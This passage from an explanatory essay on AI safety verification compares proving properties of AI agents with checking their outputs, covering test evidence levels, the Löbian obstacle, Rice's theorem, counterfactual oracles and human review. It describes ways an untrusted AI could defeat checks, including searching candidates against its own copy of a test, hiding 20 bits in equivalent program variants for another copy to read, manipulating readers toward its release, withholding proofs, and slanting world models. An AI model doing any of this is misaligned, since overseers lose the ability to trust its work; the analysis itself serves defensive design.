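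| 1 to 3 | Tests, from improvised ones to randomised variations on a template | How the system did on the cases tried |
| 4 and 5 | Fuzzing, in which software uses the system's responses (and at level 5 its internal states) to generate harder tests | How it did on cases chosen to break it |
| 6 and 7 | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | No definite limit on the risk |
| 8 | A search with a formula for how much it has covered so far | How much remains uncovered |
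| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be 0 | A limit on the risk, if the world model is right |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read | The limit and the reason for it |

They write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. For formal proofs, level 9 is enough, because people only have to understand the small proof checker. Their looser definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows evidence from levels 6 and 7.

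Part of the case against relying on tests is statistical. A car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without help from its test driver. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a car that does this probably fails less than once in a million miles, but 95% confidence takes about three million miles without help. The estimate also assumes that the roads stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

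An agent and an artifact that face similar dangers need about the same level of evidence on this scale, though the work needed to reach that level can be very different. Tests are weakest against someone who has looked for the gaps in them, and both agents and artifacts can face that problem. If an untrusted AI writes a program that misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss the fault 99.9% of the time. An agent on the open internet may have no such planted fault, but the people and AIs it deals with can search for inputs that make it fail.

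### The range of cases

An agent-level guarantee has to hold for every request an AI might receive, an output-level guarantee only for the request somebody actually made.

Suppose the AI writes controllers for water tanks. A proof that it only writes safe controllers has to cover every possible request, and a request of 1,000 word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^5,000 forms. By comparison, the random-walk certificate for the draining tank covered only nine water levels.

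However, the number of cases is only a rough guide to difficulty. A sorting program accepts infinitely many lists, but a short proof can cover them all by showing that each step keeps some simple fact true. The table compares what must be proved for each design.

| Design | Statement to prove | Cases the proof must cover | How long it must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | The machine pursues what the person wants | Every situation the machine meets | As long as it runs |
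| Verified network | The outputs stay within stated limits | Every input in a stated region | As long as people use it |
| Certified controller | One system stays within its limits | Every state that system can reach | One run, or indefinitely |
| Verified program | The output meets the specification | Every input the program accepts | One run |
| Verified action layer | No forbidden action passes | Every action an AI could request | As long as it runs |
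| Learned harm estimator | The estimates are close to the correct probabilities | Every action the agent could propose | As long as the agent runs |

The action layer's guarantee is universal in Moon and Varshney's ranking, so its range is one of the widest in the table. Yet its proof took seconds, because the layer is short, ordinary code that keeps a few simple facts true. A verifier can rarely find such facts about a trained network, so even a modest range of inputs can be too large to verify.

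Narrow proofs can also miss problems that arise when components are combined. Suppose two controllers draw power through the same cable, and each comes with a proof that it never uses more than 60% of the cable's capacity. Both proofs are correct, but together the controllers can overload the cable by 20%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend compositional reasoning, in which engineers start with a requirement for the whole system and divide it into requirements for the parts. Here they could limit each controller to 50%, but they would have to know that the controllers share a cable, which they couldn't learn from either proof.

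### How long the guarantee lasts

A proof about a longer period gives the world model more chances to be wrong. With an error probability of 0.001 per step, the simple bound given earlier on the probability of no errors is about 37% for 1,000 steps and 99% for 10. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it has passed verification again. A shorter period also makes each proof easier.

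But re-verification improves the odds only through what people or monitors learn between proofs. Running the same proof again with the same model gives the same answer, and splitting 1,000 steps into a hundred periods of ten, each with a 99% chance of success, still leaves about a 37% chance of getting through them all. If people or monitors catch nine out of ten model errors before any harm results, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001 per step, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to about 90%. The new proof can also start from the system's actual state, so it doesn't have to cover every state the system might have reached.

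Short periods are also risky, because a proof about the next few minutes doesn't cover harm that arrives later. Suppose the tank is at level 3 and a faulty controller only ever adds water, one level a minute. A proof that the tank won't overflow in the next six minutes succeeds, since the level reaches only 9. The next proof fails, but the emergency drain takes a minute to open, so it can no longer prevent an overflow. Each proof must therefore also show that the backup will still be able to recover the system when the period ends.

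This method suits outputs better than agents, though engineers can use it for both. A payment finishes almost at once, and a verified layer can check the next one in microseconds. Repeating a proof about a whole network may take hours, and the old proof no longer applies if the network has learned something since.

### Situations without a specification

The main argument for agent-level guarantees is that an AI with the right aim also behaves well in situations that no specification covers. Suppose the payments agent has a genuine £900 invoice with a matching purchase order, but the supplier went bankrupt this morning and will never deliver the goods. The company has no rule about bankruptcy, so the verified layer allows the payment. An agent that shared the company's aims would hold the payment and ask. The Minecraft assistant did something similar on a small scale when it removed misplaced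 blocks that the player had not yet touched.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications, on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, such as a spending limit. Level 6 covers comprehensive safety properties that take much more work to write, and level 7 encodes everything people might want, in every context. Most of the output-level proofs in the earlier cases use specifications at about level 3. An agent-level proof would need the equivalent of level 7 to guarantee good behaviour towards the bankrupt supplier and in every other unexpected situation.

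Russell's design is meant to provide this coverage without a written specification, but it depends on the machine's model of people. Errors in that model can affect more of the machine's behavior than an error in a single rule. A wrong spending limit causes errors in the company's payments, but a machine that misreads people may make mistakes in everything it does for them.

Users who check outputs can avoid part of the problem by giving the AI only tasks they can specify. This works for tank controllers and sorting programs, but much of what people want from a general assistant has no specification. A company could also put an agent trained to share its aims behind a verified layer. The proof would guarantee a limit on the agent's spending, but the company would rely on training, without a proof, for how the agent deals with bankrupt suppliers.

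### When the artifact is another AI

The advantages of checking outputs shrink as the output becomes more like an agent. A controller that runs a power grid for ten years has to be right for as long as an agent doing the same job. If the controller is a neural network, verifying it involves the same problem of undecided units as verifying any other network. If a user asks an AI to build a better AI, the output is itself an agent, so verifying it requires a proof about an AI system.

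*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system in which this can happen repeatedly. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now yields higher utility than keeping the old code. When it finds both, the machine switches, and the new code may replace any part of the old, including the proof searcher.

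If the machine keeps its old code, it can continue searching for a better rewrite, so the proof also has to show that waiting for one isn't worthwhile. The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time or memory.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a similar agent with an untrusted producer. The producer, called the suggester, proposes an action with a proof in some formal theory T that the action is at least as good as a fallback, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof, then takes the action if the proof is valid and uses the fallback if it is not. Rewriting its own code is also an action, so the same check seems to cover both ordinary decisions and self-improvement.

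### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked whether an agent of this kind could approve a successor much like itself. They call such agents tiling agents, because each one approves the next in a repeating pattern. In the version by Fallenstein and Soares, the difficulty arises as follows:

1. The agent acts only on proofs in T or uses its fallback. People who believe that T proves only true statements can therefore trust it.
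2. The suggester proposes a successor that works in the same way. The agent needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the successor's own fallback.
3. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either use its fallback or have a proof in T that its chosen action is at least as good.
4. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, the agent needs the principle "if T proves φ, then φ is true", where φ is the claim about that action. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs this principle for all of them.
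5. Löb's theorem says that if T proves this principle for a statement φ, then T also proves φ itself. T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, including the worst one.

So if T is sound, the agent can't complete step 4, and it can't use this argument to approve a successor that is exactly as safe as it is. People outside the system can complete that step because they believe T is sound without having to prove it within T.

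Adding the principle to T as an axiom makes things worse. Suppose an agent's goal is to press a button at some point. It can press the button now, or wait a minute and face the same choice again. It reasons that in a minute it will either press the button or have a proof that it will do so later, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way every minute and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Without the extra axiom, the agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once.

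Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle. The simplest uses a sequence of theories in which T₁ can prove that T₀ is trustworthy, T₂ can prove the same of T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't approve another successor.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory can prove that the next one is right about certain statements, so the rewrites never have to stop. These are statements that something holds in every case, where a computation can check any particular case, such as "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world before t." Many safety properties have this form.

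Another approach replaces proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers would keep their properties over time. But avoiding Löb's theorem may not be enough, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system still ran into the procrastination paradox. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) keeps to logic. It shows that several standard systems of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and it proposes two that avoid the obstacle.

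Designers can also restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that approving one action is easier than approving every judgement another agent might make. It suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, built a small working system with a separate check on self-modification. Its programs can change the interpreter that runs them, but only with a proof that the proof assistant Lean accepts. In her example, a program changes the interpreter so that a number followed by other numbers means multiplication. The expression (2 3 4), which had no meaning before, now gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because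 this would alter programs that already worked. The changes can come from an untrusted language model. People can also let programs modify the rules for accepting changes, but each such modification must pass a check one level up.

Amin's system does not have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, since it relies on Lean for that. The Löbian obstacle arises when the safety of a successor depends on the truth of whatever the successor will prove. It doesn't arise for a payments agent whose last step caps every payment at the remaining daily limit, because an agent can prove from its successor's code alone that the successor will stay within that limit. It also doesn't arise if people keep a fixed proof checker outside the AI and send every successor's outputs through it, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. There is still no fully satisfactory solution for an AI that must approve its own successors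 without such a checker.

### Does Rice's theorem rule out verification?

Critics of provable safety often cite Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can always stop and correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. For any proposed checker, a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker outputs "never deletes", the program deletes a file. If it outputs "deletes", the program stops without deleting anything, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

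In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply the same construction to an automated gate that decides whether to accept an AI's update to itself. They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. This holds even if the gate can use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time. It also holds if the gate only has to find one improvement among the proposals whenever there is one.

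A gate can succeed if people limit how long each evaluation runs and how many updates an AI may propose, because the gate can then try every update. But its guarantee applies only to the score it measures. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. For example, suppose each update lets the AI solve one more problem on a test but makes it fail five problems outside the test that it could solve before. After 20 updates, the AI solves 20 more problems on the test but 80 fewer overall.

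*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, that absolute verification of a fixed, highly general AI is structurally impossible. It argues that the same obstacle arises if the AI modifies itself or if people ask a more capable AI to verify it. It also argues that the limit applies to real computers, even though their finite memory might seem to exempt them from Rice's theorem. For this it uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite structures.

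Both theorems are about procedures that must handle every case. They don't rule out proving a safety property of a particular AI on a particular computer, and the proofs about the aircraft networks show that this is possible for some trained networks.

Omohundro replies to critics that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems whose safety they can verify. The theorem by Moser and colleagues allows this. A gate that rejects every update is sound, and so is one that accepts only updates with a valid proof. The second gate will reject some good updates, which is acceptable if enough useful ones come with proofs. A program written to fool the checker has no valid proof, so the checker rejects it.

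Designing for verification works better for outputs than for AI systems. An AI can write a short program in a style that suits the verifier and try again if the proof fails. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the user may have a verified program within a day. A developer who rejects a large network because nobody can verify it may lose months of training. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) warned that formal verification is hard to apply to physical systems, especially those not designed with verification in mind.

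Designing a program to be easy to verify also can't supply a missing specification. Suppose a verified program sends ordinary queries to another company's database, and one harmless-looking sequence of queries triggers an unknown bug that erases the data. The program may be easy to verify against every requirement its user wrote. Proving that it will never cause this damage would require either the database's code or a ban on contacting the database.

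## What each design assumes about the AI

People who favour checking outputs often present it as a way to use an AI without trusting it. Tegmark and Omohundro want designs that stay safe even against hostile artificial general intelligence. Philipp requires his system to work even if a coding agent behaves like an adversary that gains whenever its work passes a check, though he doesn't assume that his agents want to harm him.

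A proof checker gives the same answer whoever wrote the proof, so the check itself doesn't depend on the AI. But the user still depends on what the AI does before the check, on which acceptable artifact it submits, and often on its help with the specification. The table shows what the guarantee assumes in each of the six cases.

| Design | The AI's motives | Its competence | Its confinement while it works | Who writes the specification and world model |
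|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | It must want what the person wants | It must play the game well and read people correctly | None, but the off switch must work | Designers write the possible rewards and the model of people, and the person's behaviour supplies the rest |
| Verified network | Nothing assumed | Nothing assumed | It must affect the world only through its outputs | Engineers, often without a world model |
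| Certified controller | Nothing assumed, if the model and specification are right | It must find a controller and a certificate, or the user gets nothing | Full, until the checker accepts the controller | People and AIs together, with human audits |
| Verified program | Nothing assumed, if the specification is complete | It must find a program and a proof, or the user gets nothing | It must be unable to alter the specification or the checker, or to do harm as it works | People, or AIs with human review |
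| Verified action layer | Nothing assumed about forbidden actions | It must be unable to find a way round the layer | Permanent, since every effect must pass through the layer | In the PocketFlow proof, Claude models working from a template |
| Learned harm estimator | Nothing assumed about the agent, but the estimator must have no goals | The estimator must be about as capable as the agent | The agent must wait for approval | Nobody defines harm formally, and the estimator learns its theories from data |

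The entries in the motives column don't consistently follow the division between verifying agents and verifying outputs. The proof about a verified network is agent-level, but it assumes nothing about motives because the verifier works with a finished formula. The harm estimator is an AI that checks outputs, and the guarantee depends on the estimator's motives.

Output checking relies most on confinement. Dalrymple and colleagues say their framework leaves the choice of confinement methods open, so someone else has to supply them. Moon and Varshney must assume that the AI can act only through their layer, which they call effect exclusivity, because Dafny can't detect an action that bypasses it.

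### A producer that searches for loopholes

Suppose a company accepts artifacts that pass a test, and one candidate in a million passes the test yet does harm. If a producer submits 1,000 artifacts without selecting for or against this flaw, the chance that at least one is harmful and passes is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%.

Suppose the producer wants to get a harmful artifact accepted and has its own copy of the test. It can privately test ten million harmful candidates and submit only one that passes, so the company never sees the failures. If each candidate has a 10⁻⁶ chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, which is above 99.99%.

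Keeping the test secret helps only when there are few submissions. Suppose the one-in-a-million chance arises because one candidate in 1,000 is harmful and the test misses one harmful candidate in 1,000. A producer that can recognise harmful candidates can submit only those. Even without a copy of the test, it has a 0.1% chance of getting its first submission through and a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 1,000 submissions.

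| Producer | Submissions | Chance that a harmful artifact gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the flaw | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Seeks harm without a copy of the test | 1 | 0.1% |
| Seeks harm without a copy of the test | 1,000 | 63% |
| Seeks harm, and tries ten million candidates on its own copy | 1 | Above 99.99% |
| Any producer facing a sound proof check and a complete specification | Any number | 0% |

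A producer can also exploit the flaw without a bad motive, by trying again until something passes. If one candidate in ten is good, only about one accepted artifact in 100,000 is harmful. But if the task is so hard that only one candidate in ten million is good, about 91% of accepted artifacts are harmful. A low error rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on hard ones.

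A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule that two redundant parts, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². If the second test also misses one harmful candidate in 1,000, the producer that tries ten million candidates succeeds only about 1% of the time. With ten billion candidates, its chance of success is again above 99.99%. If both tests miss the same kind of harm, the producer can look for that kind, and the second test adds nothing.

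A statistical bound assumes that the AI isn't searching for the exceptions the bound allows. It also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing can't easily rule out an AI that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. A sound proof against a complete specification needs neither assumption, because no harmful candidate can pass.

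But few specifications are complete, and a gap like those in the sorting examples is also a loophole. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, so they want every specification to have a level at which an AI has fully satisfied it. An AI that has to keep a tank's overflow risk below 1% can stop when it gets there. An AI that has to push as much water through the tank as possible has a reason to keep searching, and it may find an error in the world model.

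### Choosing among acceptable artifacts

Even when the specification rules out everything dangerous, the AI chooses which of the passing artifacts to deliver. If the limit on overflow risk is 1%, an AI that could reach 0.01% may deliver a controller with a risk of 0.99%. It may also deliver one that works only with a particular manufacturer's valves, if nobody thought to forbid that.

The AI's choice among valid programs can also carry a message. Suppose a program contains 20 places where the AI can write an instruction in two equivalent ways. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, versions that behave identically and pass the check. The AI can encode 20 bits of information by picking one of them, and another copy of the AI could read that information later. The proof is valid for every version, so it can't show why the AI picked this one.

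Users can reduce this freedom by having software rewrite every accepted program into a standard form, which removes the choices the software recognises. Or they can collect accepted programs from ten different AIs and pick one at random, so that a single AI with a hidden purpose has a 10% chance of supplying the program. This is much less effective if the ten AIs are copies of one model, because they may all make the same choice.

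### Influence on the people who read the output

A machine runs a certified controller, but people read plans, forecasts and explanations, which can change what they do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies this problem for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The paper deliberately assumes that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the AI, and that the AI prefers release to anything else. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle gives that answer. Checking that the answer is true may not help, since the AI can also manipulate people with a true answer.

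Like the bank forecast, an answer can make itself come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may choose such an answer. Someone who asks about future risks wants instead a warning that turns out wrong because people acted on it.

If operators always switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them. It would also gain nothing by answering well, so it would be safe and useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

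1. People ask about a quantity F that software can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives an answer o.
3. With a small probability, software hides the answer from everyone. It waits until F is known, then rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an erasure, E.
4. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

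The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where o is its answer, F is the quantity it predicts, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², so its average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Because only erased answers are scored, the oracle gets no reward for persuading a reader and does best by answering o = E(F | E), the value it expects if nobody reads the answer.

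They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In the simulation, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5, which would raise the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but not when the forecast was public.

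So users get an honest answer about a situation slightly different from their own. They also have to arrange for software to score the hidden answers. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody still tests the treatment when the answer is erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers.

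Their other design, the short list of safe answers, can fail when people combine answers. Suppose the operators are confident that none of the 32 possible 5-bit messages can do harm. Two such messages can form 1,024 combinations, and a combination may be harmful even if each message is safe by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle's objective depend only on its next answer, and that operators settle one oracle's reward before consulting another on the same question.

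A verified program of 100 lines contains far more than 5 bits. The proof covers what the code does when it runs, but not the comments, the variable names or the AI's covering note, any of which might persuade an engineer to do something. The user can avoid most of this influence by sending the code straight from the checker to the machine without reading it, but then nobody can notice what the specification left out.

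Sound advice may still cause harm if the wrong person receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes someone who appears to be defending herself and learns enough from an AI's advice to sabotage the attacker. Checking the advice alone cannot determine whom the AI should help.

### Work that the AI withholds

A checker can reject an AI's work but can't make the AI do better. When an AI fails to deliver a proof, the user can't tell whether no proof exists, the AI couldn't find one, or it didn't try. She loses time, but the failure seems harmless because she hasn't accepted anything.

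An AI's failure to provide a proof can do more harm if people then use something unverified. Suppose a company asks an AI to verify ten parts of its payment system. The AI proves nine of them correct and reports that the tenth is too hard. With a deadline approaching, the company releases the tenth part after ordinary testing. All nine proofs are valid, but the AI has in effect chosen which part is released without one. A strict rule against using unverified parts prevents this, if the company can wait. The company can also give the tenth part to several unrelated AIs. If they all fail, that is better evidence that the task is hard than one AI's report.

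AIs also withhold work for reasons their developers intended. Philipp wanted to find his system's weaknesses by having autonomous agents try to deceive it, but the agents' safety guardrails blocked or halted the exercise. He had to use a fixed catalogue of planted defects instead, and acknowledges that autonomous attackers might have found problems nobody had thought of.

### Harm before anything is submitted

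A proof about a finished program doesn't cover what the AI did while writing it. An AI that writes and tests software needs computers to work on, and developers often give it tools and network access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached real organisations' systems during testing. Checking the output doesn't protect against this kind of harm, because the AI causes it directly rather than through the output.

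In a dialogue in Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, one character suggests building an AI that only answers questions, since this sounds safer than an AI that acts. The other replies that such a system is safe only to the extent that people can give it a stable goal of doing nothing else, which is hard to formalise. Without strong confinement, output checking relies on the AI having a similar goal of submitting its work and waiting.

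One remedy is to build a producer that knows little about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proof-finding AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add facts to a formal library. It would learn from mathematics and computer science alone, never learning to talk to people about anything else. They think such an AI could do much of a verification expert's work without human-level general abilities. Its narrow training would limit its opportunities to seek power.

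Developers have since moved to general-purpose AIs, as in EasyProver and ARIA's revised programme. These AIs contain a great deal of information about people and computer networks, so users have to rely more on confining them.

A verified action layer could let the AI read the specification, write in one folder and run the proof checker, and block everything else. The user would then have one proof about what the AI can do as it works and another about what it produces. But the first proof holds only if the AI can't bypass the layer, and an AI that understood its hardware better than the people who built that hardware might be able to bypass it. People would have to rely on the motives of such an AI.

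### Is checking easier than producing?

Output checking is useful only if people can check work they couldn't have produced. With formal proofs, they often can. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each step. Someone searching blindly faces 10²⁰ sequences, while a proof checker has to examine only the 20 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise.

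John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this intuition doesn't hold in general. People take it from problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords, which they already know to be easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program can just print a word and end, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

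Proof-carrying code avoids the difficulty because the user accepts only programs that come with a proof that they stop. Wentworth's counterexample shows that formal checking is easy here only because someone has demanded a proof and written down what it must show, but it doesn't undermine formal checking itself.

Many plans have no such certificate, so people have to judge them by reading. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2022 that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development, and he expected the same of AI contributions to safety research. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who had argued that no AI output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AIs.

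Experience in research partly supports Christiano's argument. An engineer who could never have invented a new type of bridge can often find the fault in a bad design for one. But most of that experience comes from reviewing the work of people who weren't looking for faults their reviewers would miss. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of dangerous bridge designs. An AI that can predict their objections could generate many dangerous designs and submit one that they would miss. Human review, like the leaky test in the loophole example, is much weaker against a producer that searches for what it misses. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing for AIs that aren't trying to deceive, or that can't predict their reviewers well.

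Yudkowsky's claim is very strong because it covers every possible output. One way to test it is to break large plans into parts and see how much of each can be proved. A plan for protecting a city from floods might include a controller for the barriers, which can come with a certificate, and a decision about which districts to evacuate first, which people must judge. Each proved part leaves less for the AI to persuade people about. Nobody has shown that enough of a plan as ambitious as the ones he has in mind can be proved.

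The oracle in the title of his dialogue is an extreme case of formal checking, since it would tell people only whether a statement has a proof in standard set theory. A single yes or no leaves the AI almost no room to make choices or persuade people. The remaining difficulty is finding questions of this form whose answers would help with anything urgent.

### When the AI helps to write the specification

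The table's last column lists AIs as well as people. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), for example, an AI helps people write the specification and world model. Both are part of the trusted base, so no proof can correct the mistakes the AI makes in them.

The same AI might help write the tank's world model and later design the controller. If it deliberately leaves the danger of bursting a pipe out of the model, it can design a controller that exploits the gap and still has a valid certificate.

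People can use an untrusted AI's help more safely if its contributions are easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking AIs for cases in which two candidate specifications give different results, like the list with duplicates. A person can judge such a case regardless of why the AI showed it to her, but she can't tell which cases it has withheld.

ARIA acknowledges this dependence. Ammann says it is an open question how much leverage people will get from AIs, because this "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The programme therefore still monitors whether alignment methods keep working as AIs become more capable or change in kind, and reviews whether to assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

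What a design assumes about the AI can greatly change how much work people have to do to check it. Suppose an AI drafts a world model with 200 assumptions, and an expert needs an hour to check each one. If she has good reason to think the AI is honest and makes only scattered mistakes, she can check a random sample of 20 in half a week to estimate how common mistakes are. If the AI may have hidden a false assumption on purpose, she has to check all 200, which takes five weeks. She also has to look for facts the AI left out, without a list to work through.
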